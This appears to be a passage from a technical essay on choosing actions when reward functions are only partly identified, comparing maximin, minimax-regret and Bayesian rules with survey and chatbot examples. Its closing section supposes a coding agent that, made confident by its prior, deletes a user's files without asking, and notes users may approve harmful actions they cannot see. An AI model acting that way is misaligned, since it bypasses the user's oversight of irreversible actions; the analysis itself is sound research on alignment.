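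Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that a single prior and the set of all priors can both be poor descriptions of what a researcher knows. They propose a smaller set of priors that includes the researcher's own belief and allows for doubt about it. A simple version for the survey would give 80% of the weight to the uniform prior and the other 20% to any prior at all. The mean share who prefer A would then be between 0.56 and 0.60, and the probability of a majority between 72% and 92%. The 20% is a sensitivity parameter, so the analyst can't check whether it is large enough by collecting more answers from the same kinds of people. The analyst would have to defend it with outside evidence, such as how far the silent users in earlier surveys differed from the uniform prior's predictions.

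## How should a system act when the reward stays uncertain?

A developer who knows only that between 48% and 68% of users prefer response A to response B still has to decide which one the chatbot will give. The better choice is A if the true share is above 50% and B if it is below. The range includes both possibilities, so the developer needs a rule for weighing them.

The choice of rule matters only when the better option varies across the range. The stronger assumptions narrow the range to 0.58 to 0.60, and A is better at every value in it. Manski notes that decision theorists agree on rejecting an option when another is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. Choosing among the remaining options is the hard part.

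### Three rules for one survey

Suppose welfare is the share of users who get the response they prefer. The developer can give A to a randomly chosen fraction $x$ of users and B to the rest. If a share $\theta$ of users prefers A, welfare is

$$W = x\,\theta + (1-x)(1-\theta)$$

The maximin rule picks the split with the highest guaranteed welfare. Welfare is $0.52 - 0.04x$ at the lower end of the range, where $\theta = 0.48$, and $0.32 + 0.36x$ at the upper end, where $\theta = 0.68$. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $x = 0.5$. Half of the users then get what they prefer, whatever the silent users think.

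The minimax-regret rule compares each split with the best choice the developer could have made. If $\theta = 0.48$, the best choice is B for everyone, and the regret is $0.04x$. If $\theta = 0.68$, the best choice is A for everyone, and the regret is $0.36(1-x)$. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal. Setting $0.04x = 0.36(1-x)$ gives $x = 0.9$ and a worst regret of 0.036.

A Bayesian maximises expected welfare. With a uniform prior on $q$, the share of silent users who prefer A, the expected value of $\theta$ is 0.58, so everyone gets A. With the Beta(1,19) prior, under which nearly all silent users probably prefer B, the expected value is 0.49, so everyone gets B.

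| Rule | Users given A | Lowest possible welfare | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 50% | 0.500 | 0.180 |
| Minimax regret | 90% | 0.484 | 0.036 |
| Expected value, uniform prior | 100% | 0.480 | 0.040 |
| Expected value, Beta(1,19) prior | 0% | 0.320 | 0.360 |

Maximin gains less than two points of guaranteed welfare over minimax regret, and in return accepts a possible loss of 18 points if A turns out to be popular. Manski prefers minimax regret because a decision with a small worst regret is close to the best one in every possible case. He derives a general formula for the split. Let $M_A$ be the most by which A could beat B, and $M_B$ the most by which B could beat A. The fraction who get B is then

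$$\frac{M_B}{M_A + M_B}$$

which is $0.04/(0.36 + 0.04)$, or 10%, in the survey.

Manski reports that people accept diversification for investments but often object to it for medical treatments, because it treats equal people unequally. He replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, even though they receive different ones. Users who get different answers to the same question might object less than patients would, but a developer might still want to give everyone the same answer.

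Without splitting, the minimax-regret rule chooses A if the midpoint of the range is above 0.5, as *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) shows for a more general problem. The midpoint here is 0.58, so everyone gets A, as under the uniform prior. Splitting reduces the worst regret only from 0.040 to 0.036 because the range lies mostly above 0.5. With a range from 0.40 to 0.60, splitting would halve it, from 0.20 to 0.10.

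### Applying the rules to reward functions

Maximin's choice can depend on the level of each reward function, which preference comparisons don't reveal. Adding a constant to one of the reward functions can change the choice, even though every comparison stays the same. Maximising the reward of the worst-off person has the same problem. Minimax regret avoids it, because regret depends only on differences within each reward function.

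*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* (Lazzati and Metelli, ICLR 2026) gives a general framework for such decisions. The identified set $\mathcal{R}$ again contains every reward function consistent with all the feedback. That feedback can take almost any form. For example, a person might say that one step is worth 80% of a whole trajectory, or watch two drivers and say who drives better.

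The other half of the framework describes what the developer wants to do. An application consists of a set $X$ of things the developer could deploy and a loss $L(r, x)$, which is the cost of deploying $x$ if $r$ is the true reward function. If the developer wants a policy for a new environment, $x$ is a policy and the loss is its regret there. If the developer wants to know how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, $x$ is a number and the loss is the size of the error. Lazzati and Metelli choose the $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss, and call the loss that remains the uninformativeness of the feedback for that application:

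$$I = \min_{x \in X}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x)$$

The same data can be more informative for one purpose than for another. In the survey, a developer who has to split users between A and B can keep regret to at most 0.036. For a developer who has to report a single number for the share who prefer A, the safest report is 0.58, which could be off by as much as 0.10.

This measure extends the test by Skalse and colleagues, under which ambiguity is harmless only if every reward function that fits leads to the same choice. Suppose one reward function values three actions at 1, 0 and 0, and the other values them at 0.9, 1 and 0. They disagree about the best action, so the data fail the test. But a system that always takes the first action never loses more than 0.1. It can do slightly better by taking the first action 10 times in 11 and the second action otherwise, which lowers the worst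 regret to about 0.09. (The preprint suggests mixing the two actions equally, but that would lose 0.5 under the first reward function.)

Lazzati and Metelli also show how badly a system can do if it acts on an arbitrary member of the identified set, as most existing methods do. Suppose the feedback establishes only that a particular policy is optimal. The identified set then includes a reward function that values all policies equally. A developer who picked that function might deploy any policy, including the worst. The minimax choice is the policy known to be optimal, which has no regret.

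Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, long before this framework. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) reviews work from 2004 and 2006 in which Boutilier and colleagues applied it to systems that ask people about their preferences and then make decisions for them. Lazzati and Metelli add that some methods for imitating an expert, including those of Abbeel and Ng (2004) and Syed and Schapire (2007), already minimise a worst case. These methods look for a policy whose largest shortfall from the expert's, across a given class of reward functions, is as small as possible.

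### Why the safest reward function may not fit the data

A developer sometimes has to produce a reward function rather than a policy, for instance because standard training software requires one. In that case, the safest reward function to train on can be one that the data have ruled out.

Suppose a chatbot can give a frank answer, a kind one or a compromise, and two reward functions fit the data. One scores these answers 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other scores them 0, 1 and 0.5. A chatbot trained on either function gives that function's highest-scoring answer, and has a regret of 1 if the other function is true. A chatbot that always gives the compromise has a regret of 0.5 in both cases. Training a chatbot to do this requires a reward function that scores the compromise above both other answers, and neither of these functions does.

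Averaging the reward functions doesn't help. Any weighted average gives the frank and kind answers values that add up to 1, so at least one of them is worth 0.5 or more, and the compromise is never the single best answer. Lazzati and Metelli observe that earlier researchers on reward learning looked for reward functions only inside the identified set. A developer who trains on a reward function from outside that set should say so, because the function describes a safe way to act but is certainly false as an account of what the person values.

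### The Rob-ReL algorithm

Lazzati and Metelli also provide an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much more a person values one policy than another. The feedback it uses can include demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories or policies.

The algorithm first estimates how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. These frequencies determine a policy's expected return under any reward function. It then finds the smallest difference in return, $m$, that any reward function in the identified set allows. To do this, it repeatedly adjusts a trial reward function to reduce the difference, and raises the penalty on any piece of feedback that the trial function contradicts. A second search finds the largest difference, $M$, in the same way. The algorithm reports

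$$\hat{x} = \frac{M + m}{2}, \qquad \hat{I} = \frac{M - m}{2}$$

The first number is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, and the second is that error.

Their Theorem 5.3 covers errors from limited data and computing time. With high probability, the estimate's error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most $\epsilon$, and the reported uninformativeness is within $\epsilon$ of the true value. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of sample trajectories that guarantees this grows as $SAH^5/(\epsilon^2 \xi^2)$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $H$ is the number of steps in the task. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore quadruples the number of trajectories, and doubling $H$ multiplies it by 32.

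The remaining symbol, $\xi$, is a safety margin. The theorem assumes that some reward function satisfies every piece of feedback by at least this margin. This rules out feedback that two options are exactly equal. It also rules out assuming that demonstrations are perfectly optimal, so the analyst has to allow them to fall at least slightly short.

The algorithm ran 1,200 rounds of this adjustment to get the range of −0.62 to 1.02 for the simulated driver Alice's preference for steering right. It reported the midpoint, 0.20, with a possible error of up to 0.82, and its actual error was 0.19. A method that picked an arbitrary reward function from the identified set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The experiment used exact policies and transition probabilities, so it illustrates the approach but does not test the sample guarantee.

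Someone who had to steer for Alice could use the same range. By Manski's formula, the minimax-regret policy is to steer right with probability $1.02/1.64$, or 62%, and its worst-case regret is about 0.39.

The reported error is valid only if the constraints are true. An analyst can shrink it by assuming that a demonstrator is optimal instead of nearly optimal, because fewer reward functions then fit. Lazzati and Metelli warn that this lowers the measurable error but increases the error that the analyst can't measure.

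### Averaging over what the data identify

The rules so far treat the ends of the identified set as known, but a real survey only estimates them. Robust Bayes, which can report a range of posterior conclusions, also provides a rule for acting. The analyst keeps a single prior on the quantities that the data identify, $\lambda$, and assumes the worst about everything else:

$$\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta \in \Theta(\lambda)} L(\theta, x) \,\Big|\, D\Big]$$

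where $\Theta(\lambda)$ is the identified set for a given $\lambda$ and $D$ is the data. The analyst works out the worst-case loss for each possible $\lambda$ and averages the results over the posterior. The loss can be low welfare or regret. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, derive both versions for a central bank that has to choose a path for interest rates.

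Suppose the survey had 1,000 users, of whom 480 preferred A, 320 preferred B and 200 stayed silent. With welfare as the criterion, the rule still gives A to 50% of users. With regret, it gives A to about 99.9% of them instead of 90%, because there is roughly a 10% chance that more than half of all users in the sampled population both answered and preferred A. If so, A is the better choice whatever the silent users think, and giving B to a tenth of users would cause a loss of about 0.04 with no benefit. With 100,000 users, that chance is close to zero, and the share given A under regret falls to about 91%.

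Kitagawa and Martinalli also examine the common practice of estimating the unknown quantities and then acting as if the estimates were exact. In simulations based on US monetary policy, this practice had a median expected regret almost eight times that of a Bayesian rule in one version of the problem, and three times in another. Developers do something similar when they fit one reward function and train against it. But this comparison concerns errors in estimating quantities that more data would reveal, so it doesn't show that a Bayesian rule would do better on the unidentified part.

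A Bayesian with one prior reaches the same decision whether they plan it before seeing the data or make it afterwards. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) finds that this is generally not true for someone who guards against the worst of many priors, because the prior that is worst for a whole plan may not be the worst once particular data arrive. A developer who publishes a decision rule in advance may therefore want to break it later, even if the rule already accounted for everything they have learned since.

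### When the worst case is absurd

Worst-case rules give an unlikely reward function as much influence as a likely one. Suppose every credible reward function assigns a kind answer 1 unit more than a frank one, but the identified set also contains a strange function that assigns the frank answer 99 units more. A system using minimax regret would give the frank answer 99% of the time. A Bayesian system that put a 0.1% probability on the strange function being true would always give the kind answer, since $0.999 \times 1 - 0.001 \times 99 = 0.9$. But at a probability of 2% it would always give the frank answer, so an unlikely reward function can also determine a Bayesian's choice if its stakes are large enough.

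The size of the stakes may be an assumption, because noiseless comparisons don't reveal the scale of a reward function. The data can't distinguish a reward gap of 99 from one of 0.99. Lazzati and Metelli require the reward at each step to lie between 0 and 1, which prevents any one function from overwhelming the others through its scale. A developer who relies on such a limit should check whether a different one would change the decision. Bayesians also need a common scale, because they average over reward functions.

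When the identified set contains nearly everything, the rules provide little more than a default. If nobody had answered the survey, minimax regret would split users equally, with a worst regret of 0.5. If an analyst knows nothing about how choices relate to values, no policy can guarantee less than half the maximum regret. Minimax regret also may not select a single decision. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) describes a planner who estimates a policy's effect in one population and must decide whether to adopt it in another. Suppose the estimate has a standard error of 4 points. If the effect could differ between the populations by more than about 5 points, infinitely many decision rules share the smallest possible worst regret, and they can lead to different actions for the same data.

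Minimax regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose A is worth 5 under one possible reward function and 0 under the other, while B is worth 0 and 4. A's worst regret is 4 and B's is 5, so the rule picks A. Adding a third option worth −100 and 7 raises A's worst regret to 7 and leaves B's at 5. The third option's own worst regret is 105, so the rule now picks B. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* similarly points out that a guarantee of low regret for one set of feasible policies doesn't generally carry over to another, so it tries to learn each person's values accurately instead of finding one robust decision.

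### When the prior is wrong

Maximizing expected value can leave a developer confident in the wrong choice, however much data they collect. Suppose silent users agree with respondents, so 60% of all users prefer A. The Bayesian with the Beta(1,19) prior gives everyone B and satisfies 40% of users. Even with a larger survey, this Bayesian would remain 86% sure that A lacks a majority. Minimax regret gives A to 90% of users and satisfies 58%.

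If the Beta prior accurately describes silent users, the same caution lowers the average share of users satisfied by about 2 points, from 51% when everyone gets B to 49.2% with the 90/10 split. But if silent users agree with respondents, trusting the prior and giving everyone B satisfies a share of users 18 points lower than the split does. A developer might reasonably trust a prior based on records from twenty earlier surveys, but has much less reason to trust one that came from pretraining a language model.

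Some rules lie between the average and the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli cite Brown and colleagues (2020), who apply risk measures to a posterior over reward functions. One such measure is average welfare in the worst 5% of cases. In the survey, a Bayesian with the uniform prior who maximised it would give A to 50% of users, as maximin does. Using this measure makes the decision more cautious, but the prior still determines which cases make up the worst 5%.

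### Asking another question

A developer who can collect more feedback has to decide whether it is worth the cost. Suppose a follow-up would reveal exactly what every silent user prefers. The rules value it very differently:

- Under maximin it is worth nothing. The silent users might turn out to leave everyone evenly split, in which case welfare would be 0.50, and the developer can already guarantee that.
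- Under minimax regret it is worth up to 0.036, because it removes all regret.
- Under the uniform prior it is worth 0.002. There is a 10% chance that the follow-up would change the decision, and the average gain when it does is 0.02.
- Under the Beta(1,19) prior it is worth about 0.0024.

For a chatbot with a million users, these figures correspond to 0, up to 36,000, 2,000 and 2,400 additional satisfied users. If silent users agreed with respondents, the follow-up would satisfy 200,000 more, so the Beta figure would be far too low. A confident prior that leads to a bad decision can also make the developer unwilling to pay for the evidence that would correct it.

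Lazzati and Metelli recommend asking the question that guarantees the largest fall in uninformativeness, whatever the answer. Suppose a developer is estimating the value of accuracy, and comparisons have put it between 5 and 6.67. A question that reveals whether it is above 5.83 halves the remaining error with either answer.

This guarantee can understate what a question is likely to achieve. Suppose only half of the silent users would reply to the follow-up. In the worst case, everyone who replies prefers B. The range is then 0.48 to 0.58, and the worst regret falls only from 0.036 to 0.032. But if more than a fifth of those who reply prefer A, the developer can be sure that most users prefer A, and no regret remains. A Bayesian calculation takes into account how likely this is, but the worst-case calculation doesn't. Minimax regret also doesn't show in advance how many questions a developer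 will need. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* points out that the method of Boutilier and colleagues limits the regret once the answers are in, but not the number of questions needed to reach a given level of regret.

The system's own actions can also produce evidence. If the developer randomly gives A to 90% of users and B to the rest, this amounts to an experiment, and the developer can compare the two groups' reactions. Manski proposes repeating the minimax-regret calculation for each new group of people as results come in, an approach he calls adaptive diversification. Each group gets the best split given what the planner knows at the time, so the planner never gives one group a worse split to benefit later ones. Kitagawa and Martinalli note that policymakers who re-optimise in each period overlook the value of learning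 from their own actions. A Bayesian who plans ahead can account for that value, and might accept worse results now to learn more. In the survey's case, the experiment would help only if silent users reacted in a way the developer could observe.

### Deferring to a person

A system that doesn't know whether an action is good can also let a person decide. Suppose a coding agent could delete some old files. Deleting them might be worth anything from −4 to 10 to the user, and leaving them alone is worth 0. The agent could instead ask the user, who knows the right answer but loses 1 unit to the interruption.

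A system using maximin leaves the files alone, because that guarantees 0, while asking could end in a loss of 1. A system maximizing expected value under a uniform prior deletes them, because deleting is worth 3 on average and asking is worth about 2.6. A system using minimax regret asks, because its regret is then at most 1, the loss from the interruption. The worst-case regret is 4 for deleting, 10 for leaving the files alone, and about 2.9 for the best random mixture of the two.

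The expected-value agent would ask if interrupting the user reduced expected value by less than about 0.57. But if its prior made it certain that the deletion was worthwhile, it would see no benefit in asking. It defers only while it is uncertain, and a prior can remove that uncertainty without any evidence from the user. A minimax-regret agent has a reason to ask as long as the identified set includes both good and bad outcomes. It can ask too often, though, because it would interrupt the user even if a harmful deletion were extremely unlikely.

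Deferring to the user works less well when the user's judgement is poor. If the user would wrongly approve half of all harmful deletions, the worst regret from asking rises to $1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3$, slightly more than that of the random mixture. The user's approval is also preference data, so the agent still needs an assumption about how the user's choices relate to what they value. A user who sees only part of what the agent did may approve a harmful deletion because it looks harmless in the log. In that case, showing the user what is in the files could help more than asking for approval more often.
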